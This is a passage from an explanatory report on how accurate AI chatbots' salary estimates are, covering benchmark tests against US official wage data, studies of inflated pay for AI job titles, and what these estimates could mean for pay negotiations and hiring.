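# How accurate chatbot salary estimates are and how they could affect pay negotiations and hiring

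## What is a chatbot salary estimate, and who uses one?

A chatbot salary estimate is the figure that an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gives when someone asks what a job pays. Workers use these figures to judge a job advertisement, an offer or their current pay, and employers use them to set salary ranges and decide what to offer. Both groups have long been able to consult government wage statistics, salary websites, surveys that compensation firms sell, and colleagues. Chatbots draw on much of the same public material and return a number within seconds, often with little indication of what the number includes or how old it is.

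Suppose a candidate is interviewing to be a Software Developer II, a programmer one step above entry level, at a technology company with 500 to 1,000 employees in the western United States. The candidate asks a chatbot what the job pays, and the hiring manager asks one what the company should pay. Payscale's *Using ChatGPT for benchmarking is a terrible idea*, a web page by a company that sells salary data, reproduces a real ChatGPT answer to the manager's question. It gives an average base salary of $105,090 according to one source and $133,490 according to another. If the manager relied on the source with the lower figure and the candidate on the source with the higher one, they would enter the negotiation $28,400 apart.

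The average for this job in Payscale's own data was $122,500. One of ChatGPT's figures was about 9% above that and the other about 14% below it. Payscale focuses on the high figure and warns employers about inflated offers, but an employer who trusted the low figure would have made a larger mistake by offering too little.

### Three different requests

People can ask a chatbot what a job pays on average, what a particular person could earn in it, or what salary that person should ask for. Much of the confusion about whether chatbots "get salaries right" comes from treating these three requests as one.

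A job's average pay is a fact that anyone can check against published statistics. *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), a study of pay questions by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ends with invented exchanges about average pay. In one, a person considering training as a medical sonographer asks what the occupation typically pays in the United States, and the sample answer is about $89,340 a year.

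An estimate of what a particular person could earn is a forecast. It depends on experience, the employer and the hours, and sometimes on things only the employer knows, such as its budget or what it pays people already doing the job. Another of OpenAI's invented users is a nursing assistant in Houston with about a year's experience who wants a realistic figure. The sample answer is $36,940, the benchmark average for nursing assistants across the Houston area. The accompanying text mentions hospitals, night shifts and overtime, but the figure isn't adjusted for the user's experience.

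A figure that a chatbot recommends asking for or offering is negotiating advice, not a salary estimate, even when the chatbot gives both in the same paragraph. A good figure depends on the candidate's other offers and the employer's likely reaction, and no statistical agency publishes it. A sensible opening figure may also be higher than the candidate expects to be paid.

A chatbot's salary estimate often comes with negotiating advice. Korn Ferry's *Becoming Your Own Expert on Pay* (2026), an article by a consultancy that advises employers on pay, opens with a manager who consulted ChatGPT before asking for a raise and had industry benchmarks and wording for the request in four minutes. OpenAI's sample answer for a would-be assistant store manager gives a Chicago benchmark of $48,530 for retail supervisors, then suggests that the candidate cite it when negotiating. An error in the estimate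 would carry over into the advice. But a chatbot can report an average accurately and still give poor advice on what to ask for, so testing either the estimate or the advice reveals little about the other.

### Look-up and recall

A chatbot can either look up a salary figure or recall one from what its model learned in training. The model learns by predicting large amounts of text, some of which contains salaries, and a recalled figure draws on the patterns it learned. That figure has no single source or definite date. It may blend a government table from one year with job advertisements from another, and it cannot reflect anything published after the training text was collected.

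In look-up, the chatbot runs a search, reads some of the pages it finds and takes a figure from them, so the quality of the answer depends on the page. A user can ask for an official source, as OpenAI did in WorkerBench, its own test of ChatGPT's pay figures. Otherwise, the chatbot may take its figure from a job board or a salary website, and the figures on two such sites can differ by more than a quarter, as they did for the software developer.

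A chatbot that looks up salaries can also find an accurate figure for the wrong place. In HR Reporter's *3 million messages*, an article for Canadian personnel managers, Louisa Benedicto of the recruitment firm Hays compared answers from Microsoft's Copilot with the Hays salary guide. She judged them "very inaccurate" because much of the material came from American sources. This was one recruiter's spot check against the firm's own guide, and the article gives no error figures. A citation makes this kind of mistake easy to catch, but a figure the chatbot recalls without looking it up has no citation to check.

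### What official pay data measure

The usual benchmark for checking a salary estimate in the United States is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the newest results, for May 2025. They cover about 830 occupations nationally, by state, and in roughly 530 metropolitan and other local areas.

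An occupation is broader than a job title. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies people by the work they do, regardless of their training. Its methods handbook, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, gives the example of an engineer employed as a drafter, who counts as a drafter. The bureau's tables don't show levels set by individual employers, such as the "II" in Software Developer II.

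For each occupation the agency publishes a mean (total pay divided by the number of workers), a median (the pay of the worker in the middle) and percentiles (nine workers in ten earn less than the 90th percentile). The mean and the median are both correct answers to what a job pays, but they can differ substantially. Across all US jobs the mean is $33.54 an hour and the median is $24.51, because very high earners pull the mean up. For general and operations managers, one of the country's largest occupations, the mean is $134,940 a year and the median is about $105,800, based on $50.85 an hour over a standard year of 2,080 hours.

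Location matters about as much. Registered nurses average $101,420 nationally, but about $77,000 in Alabama and $150,280 in California. If a chatbot gave a nurse in each state the national average, the figure would be an accurate official statistic, but roughly a third too high for the nurse in Alabama and a third too low for the one in California.

OEWS wages include base pay, tips, commissions and production bonuses. They exclude overtime, shift differentials, severance pay, bonuses unrelated to output and what employers spend on benefits. The survey leaves out the self-employed. OpenAI says a comparison with the official averages cannot cover equity, firm-specific pay or pay by experience, among other things, and concedes that workers often care most about such details. If a software developer's offer includes shares, the official figure may cover only part of it.

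The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts extra pay for long service as wages, so experienced workers raise an occupation's average, but the standard tables do not show by how much. The bureau partly fills this gap with a separate product, the Modeled Wage Estimates, which combines OEWS with a second survey to estimate wages by job characteristics.

The official figures are also estimates. The agency pools six rounds of responses over three years and adjusts the older ones to the present, but according to its handbook, sudden changes in pay still appear only gradually. About a third of the sampled workplaces do not respond, so the agency models their pay from similar workplaces that do. For many employers, the survey records wages only in 12 bands, one of which ran from $112,320 to $144,559 in the 2020 edition. So a chatbot figure within a percent or two of the official mean is, for practical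 purposes, the same.

### From an estimate to a salary

A wrong salary estimate affects pay only if someone acts on it. When a candidate uses an estimate, it changes what they believe the job pays, which shapes how much they ask for. The employer responds with an offer, and the negotiation ends when they agree on pay or either side rejects the other's terms. The process can take fewer steps when an employer uses the estimate, because a manager who believes it can write it into the offer before the candidate names a figure.

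The estimate may lose influence at each step. The candidate may distrust the chatbot, or believe it and say nothing. Only 30.4% of new hires surveyed by the job site ZipRecruiter had negotiated their offers (Munis, 2026, *Desperate job seekers are abandoning the idea of a ‘dream job’*). The other seven in ten made no counteroffer, but an estimate could still have affected which jobs they applied for or the lowest pay they were willing to accept (which economists call the reservation wage).

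Some researchers have measured the salary figures that models produce. Others, mostly before chatbots existed, have measured what people do with pay information, including anchoring, in which an early number pulls later ones towards it. No published study appears to have followed a chatbot's figure through to a signed contract, so any claim about how these estimates affect agreed pay combines results from different experiments on different subjects.

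### Who asks, and about which jobs

The largest body of evidence on use comes from OpenAI, which ran automated classifiers on a de-identified sample of conversations. In January and February 2026, Americans sent consumer ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings.

Pay calculations, such as converting $29 an hour to $60,320 a year, make up 26.3% of the messages that OpenAI sorted by type. Questions about a specific role account for 18.5%, about income from one's own business for 18.4%, about a specific role at a named company for 11.0%, and about an occupation or career for 10.5%. The questions about a role, a role at a company, or an occupation add up to 40%. If the same shares hold for all 3 million daily messages, users want something like a salary estimate in about 1.2 million of them.

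The count is of messages, and one applicant may send a dozen. It also leaves out every other chatbot. OpenAI categorized the questions by subject (a role, a company, an industry) and not by purpose, so the data don't show how many people just wanted information, how many wanted a figure to ask for, or how many were managers writing an offer. The mix of questions varied little by gender, as far as OpenAI could infer gender from first names in a worldwide sample. The share of pay calculations was 3.2 percentage points larger among users with typically feminine names, and most of the other differences were smaller.

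Some occupations attract far more pay questions than their share of employment would suggest. The most over-represented group is arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, followed by management, healthcare practitioners, and computer and mathematical work. Office support, food service and production are the most under-represented. OpenAI's explanation is that people ask about pay where it is hard to observe or open to negotiation, and two correlations lend this some support. An occupational group's share of pay questions has a correlation of 0.69 with the spread of pay inside the group (the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile) and of 0.44 with the group's median pay, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect positive one.

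Neither figure is strong evidence. OEWS has only 22 such groups, so the correlations rest on very few points, and they use each group's raw share of messages, which depends partly on how many people work in it. If the pattern is real, though, people are asking most often about the kinds of work in which an average, however accurate, is least informative about any one person's pay.

Surveys give a better idea of how many people are involved, although most of the sponsors have something to sell. In 2025 Payscale surveyed 1,000 US employees and 500 leaders who deal with pay. Of the employees, 18% got salary information from AI assistants, and 27% of those said it had inflated their expectations (DeRose, 2025, *Even AI tools like ChatGPT think your employees should be making more*). That is about 5% of all the employees surveyed. WorldatWork, an association for pay professionals, adds from the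 same research that 32% of workers said AI had confirmed their salary was where it should be, while 54% came away confused or conflicted about their pay. These findings don't establish that the chatbots' figures were too high, because workers whose expectations rose may have been underpaid.

A newer poll suggests wider use. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,131 US adults in June 2026 for Ruth AI, which sells an AI career adviser for women. According to Allwork.Space's *New Harris Poll And Ruth AI Study* (2026), one adult in three had used AI for advice about money at work, including salaries, raises, bonuses and negotiation, and 47% would let an AI negotiate their salary. HR Dive reported from the same poll that more than half of millennials had asked AI about such matters. The one-in-three figure is not directly comparable with Payscale's 18%, because Payscale asked a narrower question of a different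 population. Quinnipiac University (2026), which has no such product to sell, asked Americans in March about eight uses of AI and found that 51% had researched a topic with it and 15% had sought personal advice, but it did not ask about pay.

On the employer's side, the most quoted numbers also come from Payscale. Its 2026 survey of compensation practices found that 42% of respondents used general AI tools such as ChatGPT, for any purpose, and that 22% trusted them to support pay benchmarking. *HR Professionals Cautious About Using AI Tools for Pay Benchmarking* (Ervine, 2026) reports more specifically that 19% of respondents had personally used AI for market pricing and benchmarking in the previous six months, and that 28% were hesitant about using any AI for pay decisions. Payscale sells a rival benchmarking tool, and the page that calls the 22% "worrying" ends with an invitation to book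 a demonstration.

SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% worked in HR departments that used AI, most often in recruiting. Tom McMullen of Korn Ferry told WorldatWork that employers were using AI more in benchmarking and pay decisions, but that most were still at an early or moderate stage.

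## How close do chatbot estimates come to official pay figures?

Chatbots can report national average pay almost perfectly when the user tells them to find it in an official source. In WorkerBench, OpenAI's test of ChatGPT, the answers differed from the government's figures by 0.1% on average. There is much less evidence about salaries that a model recalls from training. In one large collection of such salaries, from a study of invented worker profiles, the estimates for chief executives ranged from twice to 15 times the official median. Even an accurate average can differ by tens of thousands of dollars from what a particular person could earn.

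### Measuring the error

Suppose a chatbot estimates the pay of three jobs, and someone compares its answers with official pay data:

| Official pay | Chatbot's estimate | Error in dollars | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $44,000 | +$4,000 | +10% |
| $80,000 | $76,000 | −$4,000 | −5% |
| $200,000 | $210,000 | +$10,000 | +5% |

The signed error is the estimate minus the official figure, as a percentage of the official figure. A positive error means the estimate is too high.

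The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses in dollars, whether the estimates were too high or too low. Here it is ($4,000 + $4,000 + $10,000) / 3 = $6,000. The mean absolute percentage error is the same average for the percentage misses, here 6.7%. The two measures can point to different problems. The highest-paid job accounts for more than half of the total dollar error, but the lowest-paid job has the largest percentage error.

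Averaging the errors with their plus and minus signs gives the mean signed error, which researchers often call the bias. In this example it is about +$3,300, so the chatbot's estimates are too high on average. But errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the chatbot had been exactly right about the third job, its bias in dollars would have been zero, even though its other two estimates were each $4,000 off. A small bias is therefore reassuring only if the mean absolute error is also small.

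One or two very large overestimates can also dominate an average percentage error, because a salary estimate can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount.

### Looking up a national average

WorkerBench compares answers from GPT-5.4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, with the 2024 OEWS mean wage for each detailed occupation. Detailed occupations are the finest level of the government's job classification, where registered nurses, for example, have their own category. OpenAI included only occupations with a directly available annual wage. That rule would exclude some entertainers, for whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes only an hourly figure. Yet relative to the field's size, people ask ChatGPT about pay in arts and entertainment more than in any other field.

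For each occupation, the prompt asked for the mean US wage in 2024 and ended with the instruction "Use an official source." The model had to return the annual wage, the year and the source in a fixed format. The results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | $101 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.1% |
| Mean bias | $37 too high |
| Estimates within 10% of the official figure | 99.8% |
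| Estimates within 20% of the official figure | 99.8% |

The last two rows are identical, so practically no estimate missed by between 10% and 20%. The remaining 0.2% missed by more than 20%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of occupations it tested, but OEWS covers about 830, and 0.2% of those would be one or two. A 25% error on one job paying $80,000 would by itself add $25 to the mean absolute error across 800 occupations. The typical error was therefore probably smaller than the $101 average, and many estimates may have matched the official figure exactly.

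A mean absolute error of $101 and a bias of $37 imply that overestimates contributed about $69 to the average error and underestimates about $32. One bad estimate could have caused this difference, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT inflates pay. The percentages also cover only answers that contained a number. OpenAI says a high share of answers did, but doesn't give the figure.

This tests whether a model can look up a published figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the right answer in a table, and the prompt specified the occupation, country, year, statistic and kind of source, so the model only had to find the table and copy the correct number. OpenAI largely acknowledges this, concluding that ChatGPT can serve as a "national wage look-up layer" and saying the result should be described as agreement with the bureau's published figures. A model could still take the median instead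 of the mean, the wrong year's figure, or the row for a neighboring occupation, though GPT-5.4 hardly ever made these mistakes. OpenAI was testing its own product, but anyone with the OEWS table can repeat the test.

Someone who types "how much do nurses make?" gives none of those instructions, so the chatbot must decide whether to search, which site to use and which statistic to report. OpenAI published no results for questions like this, so WorkerBench doesn't show how often ChatGPT would give the official figure without being asked for it, or how well the model would do without searching. The test also removed the difficulty of matching a user's job title, such as "Software Developer II" or "people partner", to an official category before looking up the pay.

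OpenAI's account of the local part of the test is inconsistent. The report introduces WorkerBench as a comparison with both national and metropolitan wages, but it gives only national results and lists local labor markets, along with bonuses, overtime and benefits, among the things the evaluation does not cover. The report's local figures, such as $96,480 for nurses in the Chicago area, come from sample conversations that OpenAI wrote, so they don't measure the model's accuracy. OpenAI names geography, employer, job level and compensation structure as the next step, and says user demand and difficulty for the model both appear highest in these settings. It does not appear to have published a second round. The test also doesn't cover official pay data from outside the United States, such as Britain's Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings.

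### Which official figure?

An error of 0.1% is much smaller than the gap between one official figure and another. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026), gives the benchmark as median wages, but the report gives it as mean wages. The report is presumably right, since the prompt asked for the mean. For registered nurses in May 2024, the mean was about 5% higher than the median. Nurseslabs' *Nurse Salary 2026* (2026), a guide that draws on OEWS, puts the mean at $98,430, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median at $93,600.

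OpenAI's sample answers show how easily the two can be confused. According to the report, they use the same benchmark data as the evaluation, where applicable. But the $89,340 given to the invented sonography student as "a reasonable national benchmark" is the bureau's median for that occupation, which is a good answer to the student's question but would not be the right answer in WorkerBench.

Government-backed websites can cause the same confusion. *National Wages*, a page on the US Department of Labor-sponsored career site O*NET OnLine, states that nurses "on average earn $93,600", although the table beneath labels this figure the median. The page also labels its wage data as 2025, but they match the bureau's figures for May 2024. By May 2025 the mean had risen to $101,420. A chatbot that relied on O*NET's sentence to give nurses' mean pay in 2025 as $93,600 would be almost 8% too low,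 despite citing a reputable source.

The age of the official figures can alone produce errors of this size. Nurses' mean pay rose 3.0% between May 2024 and May 2025. When OpenAI published WorkerBench in March 2026, the May 2024 figures were still the newest available, so even an answer that matched them exactly would have been almost two years out of date.

The figures a chatbot recalls can be even older. In May 2023, nurses' mean pay was $94,480 and their median pay was $86,070, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even if a chatbot recalled these figures exactly, giving them as current pay would now understate the mean by about 7% and the median by about 12%. While wages are rising, outdated figures lower chatbot estimates, whereas employers complain that chatbots inflate workers' expectations.

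### Salaries without a source

Some of the largest published evidence on recalled salaries comes from a study of another subject. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined how GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium portray American workers. The providers have since retired some of these versions. The researchers asked each model to generate a profile of a person in a given US occupation, with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. They repeated the request at least 1,000 times for each of 41 occupations, each time in a new conversation, and collected more than 1.5 million profiles. The prompt did not point to any source, so the salaries came from what the models had learned in training.

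For each occupation, the researchers compared the median salary in the profiles with the median earnings of actual workers in the 2023 Current Population Survey. That survey collects earnings from households, whereas OEWS collects them from employers. The audit's percentages are not directly comparable with WorkerBench's because the two used different surveys, statistics and years. The benchmark was also somewhat old by the time of the study, so an up-to-date salary would look a few percent too high.

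The four models put the occupations in roughly the right order by pay, with a fair number out of place. The Spearman correlation between their estimates and the official figures, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.73 and 0.80. It doesn't measure how close the estimates are to the official salaries. If a model doubled every official figure, its Spearman correlation would be 1 and its mean absolute percentage error would be 100%.

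All four models greatly overestimated the pay of chief executives. GPT-4's median salary for them was 132% above the official one, Gemini's was 1,425% above it (about 15 times as high), and the other two models fell in between. A likely reason, though the study did not test it, is that most writing about chief executives is about the heads of large corporations, while the official category also includes people who run small companies. In OEWS, which counts about 204,000 chief executives, half earn less than roughly $214,000 a year.

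The errors for chief executives are not typical of the other 40 occupations. Van der Linden and colleagues write that all four models substantially overestimated pay in high-prestige occupations, but they give percentages only for chief executives. Their appendix plots the rest on a chart, where the errors for chief executives are so large that they run off the edge. The paper gives no average error across occupations, so we can't tell from it how far off a recalled salary usually is.

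Salaries in the profiles also vary less with the worker than real pay does. Across the occupations with usable figures, men's official median earnings exceeded women's by a median of $7,592 a year. The median gap was zero in the profiles from three of the four models and $750 in Gemini's. Male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three models gave both the same salary. The researchers conclude that the models largely treat salary as a property of the occupation. A model that gives one standard figure per job could get the average right without showing how pay varies around it.

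Inventing a profile is a different task from answering a question about pay. The prompt didn't ask for a typical worker, an average or an accurate figure, and it gave no year or city. A multimillionaire chief executive is a believable character, but the same model might give a much lower number if asked what most chief executives earn. It might also add a range or a caveat that wouldn't fit in a salary field. Other studies come closer to a real request. The prompt in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave a job title and location and told the model to reply with only a number, without naming a source to consult. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), the model Llama 3 recommended salary offers that were considerably higher than US statistics.

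The difference between WorkerBench's $101 and Gemini's result for chief executives may not be due only to search, because the two tests also used different models, tasks and benchmarks. To find out how much search helps, someone would have to ask the same model the same pay questions with and without search.

### When an accurate average misleads

The official occupation closest to the job in Payscale's example is software developer. WageDex, a website that republishes OEWS data, gives developers' national mean pay for May 2025 as $148,100 and the median as $135,980, so more than half earn less than the mean. One in ten earns less than $82,460, and one in ten earns more than $214,670.

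Now suppose that three developers in San Diego ask a chatbot what their job pays, and it correctly gives each of them the national mean. In a test like WorkerBench, all three answers would have an error of zero. San Diego's median is 20% above the national one, or about $163,000, and the local 10th and 90th percentiles are $95,420 and $223,260, according to WageDex. If the three developers could realistically expect those amounts, the errors that matter to them are much larger:

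| Position among San Diego developers | Realistic pay | Signed error of the $148,100 answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $95,420 | +55% |
| Median | about $163,000 | −9% |
| 90th percentile | $223,260 | −34% |

The lowest-paid developer would expect about $53,000 too much, and the highest-paid one about $75,000 too little. A figure for San Diego would help the developer in the middle, but the other two's pay would still be far from the local average. The percentiles also don't show why someone is near the bottom or the top, which could be because of experience, the employer or the kind of software they write.

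Pay varies by type of employer, even in occupations with fairly standard duties. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for registered nurses in May 2024 at $97,260 in hospitals and $74,360 in educational services. If a chatbot gave a school nurse the national median of $93,600, its estimate would be 26% above the median for nurses in educational services.

A chatbot without a local figure might start from the national one and adjust it for how well the city pays in general, which can make the estimate less accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages in Chicago-Naperville-Elgin* (2025) puts the area's average hourly wage across all jobs at $34.42 in May 2024, about 5% above the national average. Construction and extraction workers there earned 30% more than the national average for their group, but people in computer and mathematical jobs earned 7%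 less, at $52.08 an hour against $56.16. Part of that 7% gap may come from the mix of computer jobs in the area. The national figure would be about 8% too high for Chicago's computer workers, and raising it by 5% to match the area's overall pay would make it about 13% too high.

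## Are the errors larger or one-sided in some sectors?

Chatbots give higher salary estimates for a job when its title mentions artificial intelligence. It is less certain that those estimates are too high, because the study that measured the effect appears to have compared them with a legal minimum wage for each job rather than with what employers paid. There is even less evidence for most other sectors, since no published study appears to break down salary errors by sector across the whole economy.

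### The AI job-title study

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus of Bar-Ilan University tested whether models overestimate pay for AI jobs more than for similar jobs outside AI. They took the job details from public Department of Labor records of applications that US employers filed to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas, which are for jobs that normally require a degree. The records include the job title, occupation, workplace and pay.

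The researchers had a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, score each job title from 0 to 100 for how clearly it indicated AI work. They counted titles scoring 70 or more as AI and those scoring 30 or less as non-AI, and dropped the rest. They then matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs from the same fiscal year, occupation, state, industry and official skill level. For example, they might match a machine learning engineer in Texas with a web developer there if the government puts both in the same occupation. The final sample had 2,004 records from fiscal years 2023 to 2025, half of them for AI jobs.

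Eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, estimated the yearly salary for every record without searching the web. The prompt gave the year, job title, official occupation, city, state, industry code and number of positions, but not the employer's name or the skill level. The researchers calculated the signed error of each answer against the wage recorded in the application.

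On average, the models' estimates exceeded recorded wages by 11.03% for AI jobs and 3.51% for the matched non-AI jobs. The adjusted gap was 7.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 6.24 to 8.81).

All 11 models had a gap in the same direction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest, at 18.9 points, while the other ten ranged from 4.6 to 8.8. Without DeepSeek, the average gap would be about 6.4 points, so it accounts for some of the average gap but not most of it.

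### Changing only the title

Two matched jobs could still differ in ways the matching missed, so Trabelsi and colleagues swapped the titles in the 495 groups that contained exactly one AI job and one non-AI job. Each model saw each job's details twice, once with the job's own title and once with the other job's title. Nothing else in the prompt changed.

The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17% on average, or about $13,200 a year for a job that a model would otherwise estimate at $130,000. In the records, the AI jobs paid only 2.66% more than the jobs they were matched with.

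The researchers swapped whole titles, so they did not isolate the effect of the term "AI". Some AI titles may have contained words such as "senior" or "scientist" that their matches lacked. Matching on skill level limits real differences in seniority, but the models were not given the level and had to infer it from the title.

### What the recorded wage measures

According to the paper's appendix, the recorded wage is the prevailing wage, the minimum pay level that US authorities set for a visa-sponsored job. *Improving Wage Protections for the Temporary and Permanent Employment* (2026), a Department of Labor proposal to raise these minimums, explains that an employer must pay at least the prevailing wage or what it pays similar employees, whichever is higher. Actual pay can therefore be well above the prevailing wage but should not be below it.

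The department normally derives the prevailing wage from OEWS data. It takes the pay distribution for an occupation in a local area and picks one of four levels, at roughly the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles, according to the experience, education and supervision the job involves. This method dates from 2005, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Impact of Higher Prevailing Wages on the H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026).

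This is a serious problem for the comparison between AI and non-AI jobs. Suppose two software developers work in the same city at the same level, and one earns $150,000 while the other earns $180,000 for building AI systems. Under the OEWS method, both jobs have the same prevailing wage. The study matched jobs on occupation, state and level, which are most of the factors that determine that wage, so any premium that employers pay for AI skills within those groups would mostly not show up. The 2.66% difference in the records may come mostly from jobs in different cities within a state, or from employers who used a private wage survey, which the rules allow.

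The increase in the models' estimates when the title changed is accurate if employers pay about 10% more for the AI jobs in these groups, and entirely an error if they pay no more. The prevailing wage doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The researchers may not have used the prevailing wage as the benchmark throughout. They kept only applications in which the employer offered a single salary, not a range, and this filter has no obvious purpose unless the benchmark was the employer's offer. They also refer in places to a "reported wage". If the benchmark was the offered salary, the evidence that models overestimate AI pay is much stronger.

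The averages of 11.03% and 3.51% have another weakness because the prompt asked for the job's salary, not its legal minimum, and did not give the skill level. In fiscal year 2024, 63% of certified applications were at the two lowest levels, where the prevailing wage is well below the occupation's median. If the study's sample was similar, a model that correctly gave the median each time would have overestimated most of the recorded wages.

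The gap between the prevailing wage and typical pay can be large. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOL Proposes Rule to Increase Wage Levels for H-1B Visa*, a notice for small businesses, gives an average second-level prevailing wage of $98,987 and a corresponding 52nd-percentile wage of $123,212. A model that answered $123,212 would be very close to a typical worker's pay in the occupation, but its signed error against the prevailing wage would be +24%.

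The government may soon change the benchmark. The Department of Labor has proposed moving the four levels to about the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles, which would raise the minimums by 21% to 33%. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reported on November 12 that the proposal had reached final federal review. Against those higher minimums, the same answers for AI jobs would be roughly 8% to 17% too low instead of 11% too high. Relative to the benchmark, the estimates for AI jobs would still be about 6 points higher than those for non-AI jobs.

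### How well the findings hold up

The researchers checked whether their method of sampling or sorting jobs had produced the gap:

| Version of the analysis | Gap between AI and non-AI jobs |
|---|---|
| Main result | 7.52 points |
| Every matched group counts equally | 8.51 points |
| One pair from each matched group | 8.55 points |
| Without the model that sorted the titles | 7.71 points |

A human expert who saw only the titles agreed with the sorting model on 190 of 200. The result also barely changes when the researchers compare logarithms of the estimates and wages, which limits the influence of extreme errors. These checks make it unlikely that the gap comes from a few large groups or badly sorted titles. But every version of the analysis uses the same recorded wages, so none can detect a premium missing from those wages.

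In the title swap, an AI-related title raised the model's salary estimate by about 10%. This result doesn't depend on what the job really pays, because the test compares a model's answers with each other. The claim that models overestimate AI salaries by 11%, or by 7.5 points more than other salaries, is much less reliable because it depends on the salary benchmark.

Another experiment in the paper gives some evidence that models overrate AI. Trabelsi and colleagues asked the same 11 models how many degrees or other awards various college programs had granted, then compared the answers with official counts. Relative to those counts, the estimates were 28% higher for AI programs than for similar programs in other computing subjects. Official degree counts are not minimums, so the main objection to the salary benchmark doesn't apply. However, the difference fell to about 15% when the researchers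 kept only programs with a record from the previous year, with a confidence interval from nearly zero to 31%. The growth of new AI programs may explain part of the original result, and models that overestimate AI degrees don't necessarily overestimate AI pay.

### What a model can learn from a job title

A simpler model shows how a few words in a job title can change a pay estimate. *When using AI to predict pay, context matters*, by Decker and Hanowell, describes a model they built at the research arm of the payroll company ADP. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it predicts pay from the job title alone. Because it uses the meanings and order of the words, it can produce a figure for a title that never appeared in its training data.

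It can also produce one for a job that doesn't exist. For these invented titles, the model predicted that the middle half of workers would earn:

| Invented job title | Predicted hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Apprentice wizard | $16.36 to $21.40 |
| Person keeping a secret | $20.04 to $23.28 |
| Person keeping a great secret | $26.07 to $27.60 |
| Senior squirrel chaser | $30.43 to $35.97 |
| Chief beverage consumption officer | $48.70 to $54.32 |

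The word "squirrel" never appeared in the training data, so the model presumably relied on words such as "senior" and "chief", which go with higher pay in real titles, and "apprentice", which goes with lower pay. Adding "great" to the secret-keeper's title raised the bottom of the range by 30%, though there is no obvious reason the change should raise pay.

The figures look precise enough to be believable, which is a bigger problem when the job is real. A word in a title can mean something different outside the industry where the model learned it, and a model given only the title can't identify the industry or determine whether the title is the reason for the pay. Decker and Hanowell give the example of driving jobs that mention a commercial license, which pay more than basic driving jobs. If an employer removed "Class A" from the title but still required the license, the job's median wage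 would not necessarily fall.

Something similar could explain the effect of AI titles. If these titles are most common at companies that pay all their engineers well, a model may associate the title with high pay that really depends on the employer. The prompts in the AI job-title study left out the employer's name, so the models could not correct for this. If so, adding the name should reduce the title's effect, but the study did not test this.

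ADP's model is a demonstration that the company doesn't use in its products, and it is far more limited than a chatbot. A chatbot can consider the city, industry and experience if the user supplies them, and it may point out that a job isn't real. But many people type little more than a job title, and a chatbot that answers without asking for more has to assume typical details for the rest.

### Why errors could differ between sectors

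Wide variation in pay within some job titles makes errors larger but doesn't by itself make them one-sided. Estimates tend to be too high if they are based mainly on a job's best-known and best-paid examples, as may have happened with chief executives.

Public text also covers some jobs better than others, so models' pay estimates may be less accurate for occupations that people seldom write about. *ORQA* (2026), which tested 15 models on professional tasks, found little sign that models are more accurate on well-paid work in general. The correlation between an occupation's mean wage and the models' accuracy was only 0.22, and it disappeared when larger occupations counted for more. This is only indirect evidence about salary estimates, because the test covered how to do a job and not what it pays.

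Newer jobs may be harder for models to judge. *A technological construction of society* compared GPT-4's ratings of 580 occupations in the United Kingdom with people's ratings. The ratings were highly correlated, but GPT-4 rated many occupations much too high or too low, especially emerging digital ones. The study measured prestige and social value, so it is only a guess that pay estimates show a similar pattern.

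Another possible cause is the kind of pay figure that people publish. An article in Fortune (2025) contrasts the surveys that employers use with the "anecdotal information" available to employees, who may turn to ChatGPT, social media or sites such as Glassdoor. A model that learned from such sites could repeat their errors. Many job postings also omit pay. According to job-site data cited by OpenAI, 18.4% of US postings included the employer's pay figure in February 2020, compared with 57.8% in September 2024, with large differences between occupations and regions. In a field where few employers advertised pay, a model would have had to learn from those few, which could push its estimates up or down. No study appears to have traced an error in a salary estimate to these sites or to gaps in job postings.

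People publicly discuss pay at American technology companies a great deal, which could raise a model's estimates for the same jobs in other countries or at smaller firms. The recruiter who found American figures in Copilot's answers about Canada saw this kind of problem, though only in a spot check. *Big City Bias* (2024) examined models' knowledge of local job markets, including salaries, across US metropolitan areas of different sizes. But its measure ignored the direction of the errors, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it can't show whether the models systematically overestimated salaries.

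Old training data should put a chatbot's salary estimates furthest below current pay in the sectors where wages have risen fastest. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found notable earnings gains in the occupations most exposed to AI, although other researchers have found declines. If pay in these occupations has risen, old data would make the estimates for them too low, so it would be a poor explanation for high estimates of AI salaries.

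How companies train chatbots to give helpful answers could also matter. An earlier version of *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* tested older models and found a gap of 10.3 points for proprietary models and 4.2 for models with downloadable weights. The researchers suggested that proprietary training might reward answers that present AI as modern and valuable. But in the newer results, the average gap is about 7.0 points for the four proprietary models and 7.8 for the seven others, so the difference that prompted this explanation has disappeared. Both kinds of training could still favor AI.

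### Measuring errors in every sector

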